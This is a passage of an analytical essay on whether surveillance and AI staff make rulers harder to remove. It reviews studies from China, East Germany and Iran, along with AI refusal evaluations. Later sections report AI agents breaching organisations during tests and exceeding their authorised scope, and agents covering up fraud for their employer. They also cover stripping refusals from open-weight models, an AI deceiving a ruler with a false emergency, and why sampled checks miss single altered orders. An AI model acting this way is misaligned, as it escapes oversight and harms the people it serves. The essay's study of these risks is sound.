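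### What enhancement can do by itself

The second ruler in the opening comparison has exceptional judgement and a human staff. Enhancement alone would make her an extreme case of the same kind of ruler. She could make better decisions and, with more speed, read far more of what her officials wrote. She might know when not to send soldiers against a crowd, or notice a plot forming from dull reports. But she would still need officials to write those reports, and she would have nobody else to send if the soldiers refused to shoot.

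Copying the ruler would change this only once the copies did the staff's work. If 115 copies interviewed officials, they would help her stay informed. With thousands more as clerks and engineers, she could run much of the economy's paperwork and depend less on educated people who wanted political rights. To enforce her orders, the copies would need robot bodies or weapons they could operate remotely. By then she would resemble the first ruler, whose strength comes from an obedient staff, and her own intelligence would matter mainly because the regime's staff were copies of her.

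Of the five tasks, enhancement alone therefore helps with deciding and with the reading and listening involved in knowing, but not with enforcing or producing. How much it helps with lasting depends partly on whether an emulation can keep the ruler in office after the body dies. A cleverer ruler might also stay in power longer during her lifetime by avoiding disastrous wars and choosing better allies, but the first ruler would be harder to remove by mutiny, even if he were a fool.

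## Whether surveillance has kept rulers in power

Nobody has enhanced or copied a ruler yet, but governments have used computers to watch their populations for more than twenty years. If the surveillance view is right, this should already have made some rulers harder to remove. The most careful studies come from China, where one party governs everywhere but different places got the technology at different times, so researchers can compare them. Because the party has not fallen, researchers measure unrest, arrests and spending rather than loss of power.

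### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether Chinese police buy AI in response to unrest and whether the AI then reduces unrest. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and matched them with police contracts for facial recognition, a narrow kind of AI that identifies people by their faces. The data covered 344 prefectures, the level of government between the province and the county.

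Police bought more after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

Something else, such as a factory closure, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city also protest, but it should have no direct effect on how much software the police buy. A statistical procedure picked the most useful combinations from 18 weather measurements. Unrest predicted by the weather also increased purchases, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The procedure splits the data at random, so the estimates vary, and these are on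 the high side. The median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24.

The effect of these purchases is harder to establish because troubled prefectures bought more AI, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead studied how prefectures responded to weather that usually favours unrest. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the weather for protesters raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations where the police had an average amount of facial recognition, but by only 0.69, a quarter less, where they had one standard deviation more of it.

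The researchers did not find less unrest where state banks, hospitals and schools bought AI. They should have if the result arose because well-run local governments both buy new technology and keep their citizens content in other ways. A prefecture's past unrest did not explain the result either.

Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, but cameras combined with facial recognition reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by at least half. This supports the argument that footage is of little use until a person or software analyses it. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. To that extent, AI was already replacing some police, although people still made the arrests.

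The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to about half. No one controlled the weather, but the police decided how much AI to buy, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures could still explain the reduction. The database also contains only unrest that reached the news. If the prefectures with the most AI were also the best at suppressing news, AI would look more effective than it was. The researchers reply that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that they got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

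They also caution that their findings do not mean China owes its stability mainly to AI. They left out national events, and the party survived all 9,267 local events they studied, including those in places with little facial recognition.

### More arrests and less welfare

Surveillance could also make it cheaper for a ruler to keep people quiet. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt* that a dictator who cannot identify his most determined opponents has to spend on welfare and public services for everyone, so that moderates will not join those opponents. Once he can identify them, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

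Suppose a county has 10,000 discontented people, of whom 100 would organise a protest. Keeping all 10,000 content through welfare costs 1,000 yuan per person, or 10 million yuan, while arresting and imprisoning someone costs 50,000. If the police have to arrest ten people to catch one organiser, repression costs 50 million yuan and welfare is cheaper. If surveillance lets them arrest only the organisers, repression costs 5 million. The ruler would switch from welfare to repression once the police needed fewer than two arrests for each organiser.

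Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's police ministry proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a petitioner on the police blacklist booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop him. The second phase added street cameras.

Each phase reached some of China's roughly 3,000 counties before others. Xu compared the changes in spending and arrests in the early counties with those elsewhere. For example, if security spending had risen by 30 percent in the early counties and 20 percent in the others, Xu would have attributed the extra 10 percentage points to the system. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, and their earlier trends were indeed similar.

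After the first phase, the early counties spent 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, or 3.6 percent more by a method that accounts for each county's earlier spending. Their welfare spending still grew, but by about 31 million yuan less per county, or roughly 60 yuan per resident. The shortfall in welfare and other public spending was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending, so a lack of money after paying for more police can't fully explain it.

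Arrests of political activists nearly doubled in the counties that tried out the cameras. The increase was small in absolute terms, at about one extra prisoner a year for every ten counties, or some 60 a year across all 660 pilot counties. Xu relied on a list of political prisoners compiled for the US Congress, which leaves out arrests that human rights groups never heard about. The result held when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

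By 2017 the pilot counties were arresting no more activists than other counties. Xu suggests that the police might already have imprisoned most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide. The data can't distinguish these explanations, though the first would be a success for the regime and the second a failure. The study also didn't measure whether the arrests prevented any protests. It is good evidence that surveillance changed how officials governed, but much weaker evidence that surveillance made the party safer.

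### What informers did in East Germany and Poland

East Germany had the densest network of informers of any modern state, and its regime still collapsed in 1989. But the Stasi may have helped the regime last the forty years before that, and the regime fell only after the Soviet Union had made clear that it would not send troops to save it. Researchers have learned more about the Stasi's effects by comparing places within the country.

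The Stasi's district offices were largely autonomous, so some imprisoned more people than others. Steinert and Dworschak (2022) used this variation in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization* and found that political imprisonment in the 1980s made protest in 1989 more likely. They argue that imprisonment helped the opposition to act together. In terms of Granovetter's model of mutiny, a woman who would have joined a march only after 50 other people might have joined after ten once her brother was in prison. However, some places may have had both more prisoners and more protest because they were already more rebellious. The offices' autonomy reduces this problem but may not remove it.

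The Stasi's informers also did damage that outlasted the regime. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared places on either side of administrative borders, where the number of informers differed. After German reunification, people in the places with more informers trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more exposed to unemployment and were less often self-employed. A ruler might welcome distrust, since conspirators need to trust each other, but he would also lose tax revenue if fewer people started businesses.

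*Does State Repression Spark Protests* (Hager and Krakowski, 2022) covers communities in Upper Silesia, an industrial region of Poland, from 1945 to 1989. Each additional secret police officer in a community was associated with a 0.09 standard deviation increase in protests by the trade union Solidarity. More officers were also associated with less sabotage, measured by how many people refused to do "voluntary" work on Saturdays. People under closer surveillance thus seem to have resisted less individually but joined more collective protests.

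Hager and Krakowski later corrected some of their estimates. The link between surveillance and sabotage became stronger, but the link with protest became weaker and was no longer statistically significant. In Broadstreet's *Does Surveillance Work*, they suggest that surveillance might provoke people because it humiliates them, and describe dissidents who felt this way about constant monitoring. They also argue that the regime's heavy use of civilian informers was one of its major weaknesses.

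### Cameras and resentment

If people resent informers because the informers are their neighbours and friends, a camera might frighten them just as much but anger them less. Xu (2023) tested this in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* on more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Each student read an account of a campus issue in which the authorities used digital surveillance, human surveillance or none.

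Students who read about human surveillance trusted other people less and saw the regime as less legitimate. Reading about digital surveillance reduced trust only slightly and had no statistically significant effect on perceived legitimacy. Reading about either kind made students less willing to protest, mainly because they expected fewer others to join.

But these answers come from a questionnaire, and a student who has just read that the authorities are watching may be more careful about what she tells a researcher but just as willing to protest.

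Xu also studied the August 2015 explosions at the port of Tianjin, which killed 173 people. Online surveillance and censorship increased tenfold afterwards. A national survey of nearly 11,000 people was under way when the explosions happened. People interviewed after them were less confident that they could speak freely or petition the government than those interviewed before, but they trusted each other just as much. They also thought less of the regime, which Xu attributes mostly to the accident. The accident, rather than surveillance, could equally have made them less confident about speaking freely, although Xu found that people in provinces with more surveillance capacity were also less confident.

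People may tolerate digital surveillance more when they know less about it. Guo and Kostka point out in *Knowing Is Disturbing* that authoritarian states largely conceal such control and use propaganda to make it seem normal. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* that people's reactions depend both on how intrusive the technology is and on whether they realise that the state means to control them. People who believe a camera is there to catch thieves may therefore feel little resentment until the police use it to find protesters.

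### China's health codes and the protests of 2022

During the pandemic, surveillance in China was hard to miss. By 2022, residents of many cities needed a green health code even to enter a shop. Officials had already misused the codes against the bank customers in Henan, and the lockdowns that the codes helped enforce were causing widespread anger.

On 24 November 2022, a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, but officials denied this. Over the next few days crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and some people in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down.

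One of the world's largest surveillance systems did not prevent this. Most of the protests had no organisers for the police to arrest beforehand. Xu's experiment suggests that surveillance deters people largely by making them think others will stay at home, but videos of the first crowds showed that others were protesting.

Surveillance was more useful to the police afterwards. They stopped people to search their phones, contacted others whose phones had been near the protests and detained some of them. The crowds did not return in large numbers. But on 7 December the government abandoned most of its pandemic controls, and a week later it shut down the national travel-tracking app, which removed the protesters' main grievance. The virus was spreading out of control by then and local governments were struggling to pay for mass testing, so the protests may only have hastened the change. The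 party kept power through both surveillance and concession, and nobody can say whether either would have been enough alone.

### Iran's cameras and the killings of January 2026

Iran's government used cameras to enforce a headscarf rule that many women openly rejected. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Protests followed for months, and human rights groups counted more than 500 deaths. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras to identify women without headscarves. They sent warnings by text message and impounded cars.

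Many women kept going out without headscarves, and in December 2024 the government postponed a law that would have increased the penalties. The cameras could identify offenders, but there were so many that punishing them all would have taken a great deal of police work and risked another uprising. This is a version of the panopticon bluff from the surveillance debate. Even women who believed the cameras worked could defy the law once they saw that the state could not or would not act on most of what the cameras recorded.

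The next uprising began in late December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops after the currency collapsed. Protests then spread across the country. On 8 January 2026 the authorities cut off the internet, and security forces shot into crowds that night and the next. The government acknowledged about 3,100 deaths. The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency confirmed about 7,000, and some estimates exceeded 30,000. The shutdown made these figures hard to check.

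Cutting off the internet also deprived the state of much of its own information, because people could no longer send the messages it monitored. The government evidently thought that preventing people from organising mattered more at that point than knowing what they were saying. Surveillance may have helped the police find participants later, but the uprising ended because armed men obeyed orders to shoot. In East Germany, the security forces held back when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. Both regimes had watched their people closely for years, and the outcomes differed because of what the leaders and their armed forces chose to do.

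### What buyers of surveillance systems have achieved

Companies also sell surveillance systems to other governments. Beraja reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Governments* that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import AI from China. The Chinese study of unrest helps explain the supply. A company became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a police contract in a prefecture with a lot of recent unrest.

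It is much easier to find out what surveillance technology a government has bought than what the technology has achieved. In the 2023 paper, Xu lists Uganda, Zimbabwe, Angola, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Mozambique, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia among the importers. No opposition had driven any of these regimes from power by the end of 2025, but most of them had already ruled for decades before they bought the technology. If each had a 2 percent chance of falling in any given year, all eight would survive six years about 38 percent of the time, even without any effect from the technology.

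Some governments that imported surveillance technology still needed other methods in a crisis. When protests over fuel prices spread through Kazakhstan in January 2022, the president ordered his troops to shoot without warning and called in soldiers from Russia and its allies. More than 200 people died. Xu names Syria as having sophisticated systems for tracking opponents, but tracking them online was little help against rebels who already held territory. Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, less than two weeks after rebels began an offensive, because much of his army stopped fighting and his foreign allies did not rescue him.

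Regimes that rely more heavily on digital repression tend to last longer, but this comparison across countries cannot show that the repression keeps them in power. A regime stable for thirty years has had more time and money to build such a system than one struggling to pay its soldiers. Governments that buy surveillance technology may also lack the analysts and police needed to make it useful. If cameras alone did not reduce unrest in China, they are unlikely to reduce it much in a poorer state with fewer people to act on the footage.

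Secrecy makes successes and failures hard to count. A government has little reason to announce that an expensive system missed a conspiracy, and if the police arrest an organiser early enough, there is no protest to record. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and Russia's Sfera. They could study only systems with enough public information in English, and they acknowledge gaps because some of the systems are covert. They found that the systems in democracies and autocracies had many of the same features. In both, for example, administrative data was used for policing, and staff ignored the rules on human oversight. Since democracies have such systems too, the existence of one is little evidence of how secure a government is.

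All these systems are also much narrower than the AI in Amodei's or Barak's warnings. Xu's spending data end in 2007, the arrest data in 2017 and the Chinese unrest data in 2020, before the release of language models that could read a whole country's messages. The software found a face or a banned word, and a person usually decided what it meant. If a shortage of analysts limited these systems, the studies may understate what surveillance can do once AI replaces the analysts. They provide no direct evidence about AI that also carries out orders.

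### How much depended on the ruler

The Chinese studies compare places under the same national ruler, so differences in rulers' competence cannot explain their results. Xi Jinping governed all the prefectures, but the weather affected unrest less in those with a lot of facial recognition than in those with little. This supports the surveillance view, though the effect is modest. Because the studies cover only one ruler, they cannot show what a more or less competent one would have done with the same equipment.

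Beraja and colleagues estimated each local leader's chance of promotion from age, rank and time in office, and found no sign that the weather affected unrest differently under leaders with better prospects. But a leader's chance of promotion indicates how much they stood to gain from keeping order, which may not match how good they were at it.

*Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes how surveillance and censorship across China became more intense after Xi came to power in late 2012 than they had been under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao. Xi clearly wanted tighter control, but much of the system was already in place. Under Hu, the police ministry had finished the first phase of the Golden Shield in 2005 and started the camera programme soon afterwards. Cameras and software also improved greatly during Xi's rule, so another leader in his position might have expanded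 surveillance too.

A ruler's judgement probably matters more for how often a regime faces a crisis. Xi kept strict pandemic controls long after most other governments had dropped theirs, and a shrewder ruler might have relaxed them before anyone protested. He then gave way quickly, which a more stubborn ruler might not have done. Iran's leaders had years of warning that people were angry about the economy, and surveillance could not have fixed the currency. Once the crowds were large, the outcome in Iran depended much more on whether the security forces would shoot.

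These are only a few cases. A better test would repeat Jones and Olken's study of rulers' deaths, measuring unrest instead of economic growth, and compare countries that have a lot of digital surveillance with countries that have little. If surveillance makes a ruler's judgement less important, unrest should change less after a ruler's death in the countries with more surveillance. But Jones and Olken found only about one usable death a year, so twenty years of digital surveillance would provide about twenty, far too few to split into two groups and compare reliably.

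## Whether AI staff would obey the ruler

The facial recognition systems that Chinese police bought only identified people, and officers still decided whom to arrest. On the replacement view, AI staff would also carry out orders, so a ruler would depend on their obedience as rulers have depended on the obedience of soldiers. An AI system might refuse an order because its developers trained it to reject such orders. It might also pursue an aim that nobody gave it, or perfectly obey someone other than the ruler.

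Each failure needs a different remedy. A ruler could replace a model that refuses his orders with one that complies. A model with aims of its own might pass every test he set. Replacing the model would not help if a disloyal engineer held the passwords.

### The case for AI that can refuse

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that AI systems should have a robust sense of right and wrong, because people have averted some of history's worst disasters by refusing orders. He cited the East German border guards who did not shoot at the crowds trying to leave through the Berlin Wall in 1989, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel whose early-warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm and broke protocol by not telling his superiors, who might have started a nuclear war.

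Petrov spared the Soviet leaders a war they did not want, so even a tyrant might want AI staff who would do the same, but none would want staff like the border guards. The guards had no clear orders that night. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge at one crossing, kept telephoning his superiors, got no useful answer and opened the gate. An AI in his place would have done whatever its designers had told it to do when it had no clear orders, and a regime's designers would probably have told it to keep the gate shut.

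Patel concedes that "one person's virtue is another person's misalignment", where misalignment means that an AI's aims differ from those its makers or users intended. He would like companies to write different principles for their models and let users choose among them. That might protect people in a free country, but in a dictatorship the ruler would choose the principles for his AI staff. Patel also fears that even an elected government might ban models that refuse its orders, arguing that such independence is dangerous.

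### What current models refuse

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios drawn from the history of authoritarian rule. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. But all five complied almost every time when the request looked innocuous and only the material they were working on made its repressive purpose plain. Other AI models scored the responses, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human judgement.

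In Barak's Windows on Theory post, AI agents at a tax agency comply because they lack the context to recognise a persecution. Hall's results suggest that more context would not be enough, because his models often had the evidence and still treated the job as routine. Developers would also have to train AI staff to consider what their work is for, which Hall admits has a drawback. A request to speed up content moderation could come from an honest official or a censor, and a model that refused both would be of little use to the official.

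*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) found that between March and May, the public version of ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests, or 60 percent. ChatGPT refused all of Hall's direct requests, but Hussain also asked for things that could have innocent uses, such as a facial recognition system for several cameras. Hussain meant the requests to show the range of what ChatGPT would produce, so the 60 percent figure is not an estimate of how often it helps with surveillance in general.

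Models are more cautious when more people stand to lose power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on requests for help in gaining power, none of which mentioned illegal means. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests when nobody else would lose power, and 23.6 percent when the user would take it from someone. Within that second group, they refused 13.8 percent of requests when the loser was an individual and 41.3 percent when it was a whole society, so even then they helped more often than not.

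If a ruler ordered AI agents to audit 50,000 opponents and they refused at the overall rate for power-grab requests, they would still complete about 38,000 audits. The ruler could also choose the most permissive model, which refused about 1 percent of all requests in the study, compared with about 35 percent for the strictest. Some of those requests had nothing to do with power.

Refusal by AI staff is much weaker than a mutiny unless every model the ruler could use refuses. A soldier who refuses to shoot is still in the street with a rifle, where other soldiers can see him. A model that declines a task usually does nothing more, and the ruler can give the task to another model.

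Martorell and colleagues found that the odds of a model refusing to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the request came from a user who claimed to be an AI agent. This might inconvenience the ruler, because most orders in an AI bureaucracy would pass from one agent to another. But those agents would have official instructions to obey each other, which the models in the test lacked.

How openly a request states its purpose seems to matter in other areas too. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes tests in which most models refused over 90 percent of overt requests to violate the laws of war, but calls this ability fragile because real misuse is seldom so obvious. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) tested 17 models on real examples of influence campaigns linked to authoritarian states, and most helped at least some of the time. *I must delete the evidence*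 (2026) reports that AI agents covered up fraud and violent crime when their employer's interests conflicted with the law. A ruler would find such agents useful because they put their employer's interests above the law.

### Refusals that protect a ruler

Developers can also train a model to refuse the ruler's opponents. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the names of the cities and the government, so the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. These models were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government.

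We would expect this pattern from a regime that fears coordination more than criticism. The experiment cannot show whether Chinese law, the training data or the companies' own caution caused it.

Models from elsewhere may also protect a ruler, without any order to do so, by refusing to help critics who rely on them. For *An Export We Don't Want*, the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at the technology company Meta, asked models for politically critical material about ten countries. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that punish criticism of the authorities and 14 percent of requests about countries that do not.

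In May 2026 Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported that Anthropic had begun using his test to train and evaluate Claude. Hall welcomed this but warned that the head of an AI company, or a powerful official, could always get around any restraints on a model.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to remove such restraints from its contract with Anthropic, whose terms prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads what the government now calls the Department of War, told his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which is based on the court's opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept that wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th.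 In early March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Patel thinks the department had a good reason not to buy from Anthropic, since an army cannot rely on technology that the supplier may switch off if the supplier disapproves of a war. But he objected to the attempt to punish the company by restricting its business with military contractors. He also considers "lawful" a weak limit. The National Security Agency once collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation.

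OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of Hegseth's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes" but rules out mass domestic surveillance and the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons. An amendment of 2 March added that the department would not deliberately track Americans with data bought from companies, and that its intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. OpenAI runs the models on its own cloud service, controls the safety filters and has security-cleared engineers involved in the work.

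Critics doubted that this would work. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that outsiders would have to take the safeguards on trust, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim that the deal prevents mass surveillance misleading at best. Barak, who works for OpenAI, agreed that the contract's wording would not settle the matter, but argued that the filters need not be perfect, because mass surveillance takes so many requests. If a filter had an independent 1 percent chance of catching each improper request, a thousand of them would almost certainly set off at least one alarm, though somebody at OpenAI would then have to be willing to act on it.

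The courts divided over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for the company, calling the government's conduct "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). But Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one.

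Part of the appeals court's reasoning is relevant to any ruler who would rely on AI staff. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The judges still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

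Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dispute therefore entered December 2026 with no sign of a settlement.

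One company's refusal did the department fairly little harm, because a competitor signed within days. Anthropic could at least sue the government, win one of its cases and keep selling to everyone else. A company in a dictatorship would face the same pressure without independent judges, and its executives might go to prison. A single developer probably can't resist much more than Anthropic did in the American dispute.

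### Models that nobody can withdraw

A ruler can avoid the developer's veto by using an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer see what users do with the model, cut off a user or take the model back.

Liu and colleagues explain that filters a company runs on its own service protect only that service, whereas refusals trained into the weights remain in every copy of the model. The new owner can still change these refusals by training the model further. The ruler would need engineers and computers for this, though far fewer than he would need to build a model from scratch.

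Open models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, so a veto would still delay a ruler. Patel guessed in March that the best models of early 2027 might be capable enough for mass surveillance if someone removed their safeguards, and that open models would catch up by late 2027 or 2028. On that estimate, even if the leading companies all refused, they would delay a ruler by only a year or two. The delay would be longer for work that always needs the newest models, such as defending a government's networks against other states that have them.

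Until then, a ruler might face a version of the loyalty–competence trade-off with AI. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post on later results of Hall's test, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 91 percent of requests, while the older open model Llama 4 Maverick refused none but could barely write software. The post exaggerates the pattern, since DeepSeek was both fairly capable and mostly compliant in Hall's test. The trade-off also weakens as open models improve, whereas dictators have faced it with their human viziers for centuries.

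### When AI staff have other aims

An AI system can disobey by doing things nobody authorised, even if it never refuses an order. AI companies' own agents did this several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test of the agents' abilities. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported similar failures at Anthropic. In September, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

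METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, so the attack was not a bid for power. But a ruler who judged his AI staff by the number of protests they recorded might end up with staff who altered the records. The attack also bears on the earlier example of a mutiny, in which replacing officers with machines stopped defection from spreading because the machines ignored what the officers did. But agents that exchange messages can influence each other, and hundreds of them might go wrong together.

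The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI could take over a dictatorship far more easily than a democracy. He means a gradual takeover in which leaders hand more and more decisions to an algorithm, and he considers this much more likely than a robot rebellion. In his view, the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari — Summary*, on Pedro Doria's wiki, describes a dilemma for the dictator, who can either give decisive power to AI or keep depending on subordinates he cannot trust.

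A simple calculation supports Harari. Suppose an AI system has a 30 percent chance of persuading any one decision-maker that a false emergency is real. In a dictatorship, it has to persuade only the ruler. If a democracy requires a president, a legislature and a court to agree, and each judges independently, the AI's chance of persuading all three is less than 3 percent. The democracy's advantage would shrink if all three relied on the same AI system for their information.

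Human subordinates have gained power over rulers in this way before. The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, in control of much of the information that reached him. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius learned that Sejanus was plotting against him only because his sister-in-law sent him a letter by a trusted messenger. A ruler with AI staff would also need someone who could reach him without going through the AI.

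Dictators are not usually trusting, however. Stalin would probably have suspected an AI adviser as he suspected everyone else, and the more a ruler distrusts the system, the harder it is for the system to capture him and the less he gains from it. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues, more modestly than Harari, that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as others to AI that escapes their control. Nobody has yet seen an AI system capture a ruler, so the argument rests on how dictatorships work rather than on evidence about AI.

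### Loyalty to whoever holds the controls

An obedient AI system could also bring down the ruler if someone else gave it orders. Barak writes that an AI bureaucracy would be loyal to whoever controls the models' training or the prompts that instruct them. One can argue that this is not loyalty at all, because an AI system has no stake in the ruler's survival and would serve a usurper as readily. A colonel who has shot protesters for a dictator, by contrast, may fight for him to the end because he expects to be executed with him.

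But a ruler needs reliable behaviour more than devotion. Many of Stalin's officials obeyed him out of fear, and he ruled until he died. The obedience of AI staff becomes a weakness only if someone else can take control of them, so the ruler's safety would depend on how many people could do that and how well he guarded against them.

Suppose ten engineers can each change the AI staff's instructions alone, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of betraying the ruler in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent. If any change needs the approval of three engineers, a betrayal needs three traitors, and the chance of having that many falls below one in a thousand. Banks and nuclear forces use rules of this kind, and a ruler could adopt them without understanding how the models work.

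However, engineers do not decide independently of one another. A lost war or a collapsing currency would give all ten a reason to change sides in the same week, as Kotkin's comparison with a bank run implies. They would also know each other well and work in the same building, so they could conspire more easily than Stalin's officials could. The ruler could make them inform on each other, as Stalin did, but they would be harder to replace than most of Stalin's victims, and he would still need other people to run the data centre.

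Even so, a ruler can watch and pay ten people more easily than ten thousand officers. Having so few staff makes an uprising from below less likely but a palace coup more dangerous, because a successful conspiracy would capture the entire state apparatus at once, whereas a general who rebels usually brings over only his own troops.

### Supervising a million officials

A ruler might use AI to supervise AI, and Barak expects AI could make oversight cheaper, just as it makes surveillance cheaper. A second system from another developer could inspect the work of the first. When the two disagreed, somebody would have to decide which to believe, and the ruler has little time for that. If a million AI officials each took 100 actions a day and referred one in a million to him, he would receive 100 questions a day, more than the 72 he has time for.

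The AI officials would also decide which questions to refer to the ruler. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that this makes human judgement ineffective where militaries use AI agents to select and attack targets. Even if programmers write explicit rules for when an agent must consult a person, a language model interprets those rules. For example, if a ruler insisted on approving every arrest of a senior officer, the system would still decide whether detaining a general "for his own protection" counted as an arrest.

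Random checks would catch some of this. If 1 percent of actions broke the ruler's instructions, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If only one action in 100,000 did, their chance would be 0.3 percent. The ruler could learn from such checks whether his tax office was broadly doing its job, but they would probably miss a single altered order, such as one to open the palace gates.

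AI staff would reduce the ruler's need for some kinds of competence but not others. He would not have to understand tax law, and he could leave the software to specialists. He would still have to choose those specialists well, keep them from combining against him and notice when their reports were too good to be true. Stalin was unusually good at this. The first ruler in the opening comparison, who ignores good advice, might lack these skills. He could be safe from mutinous soldiers for years and still lose power to a few engineers because he misjudged them when he hired them.

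## Whether a ruler could do without the population's work and consent

A ruler with an obedient AI staff would need far fewer officials and soldiers, but he would still need people to grow food, run factories and pay taxes. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post, argues that this need gave ordinary people unusual leverage in the industrial age. Factories brought workers together in cities, where they could strike, and states came to rely on mass taxation and mass armies. Strikes would give workers much less leverage if they barely reduced production.

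A ruler's need for people's work gives those people leverage only if they can refuse together and if forcing them would be worse for the ruler than giving way. Stalin needed the peasants' grain, but he took it while they starved. Surveillance makes it harder for workers to refuse together, and obedient police make it easier to force them. Automation would remove the ruler's need for their work.

### Carvalho's worst case

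The economist Carvalho (2025) takes this argument to its conclusion in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an essay with no mathematical model that deliberately explores an unlikely catastrophe. He assumes that AI comes to match any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and that robots can do physical work. When industrial machines replaced muscle, workers could move into jobs that required more thought. If AI also does the thinking, workers may have no other jobs to move into.

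In his account, European elites accepted democracy and welfare states partly because unrest threatened their safety and factories, and partly because they needed healthy, educated workers. Even a selfish ruler would pay $100,000 for a child's schooling if it raised the taxes the child later paid by $150,000. If AI took the better jobs and the extra taxes fell to $20,000, he would lose $80,000 on every child.

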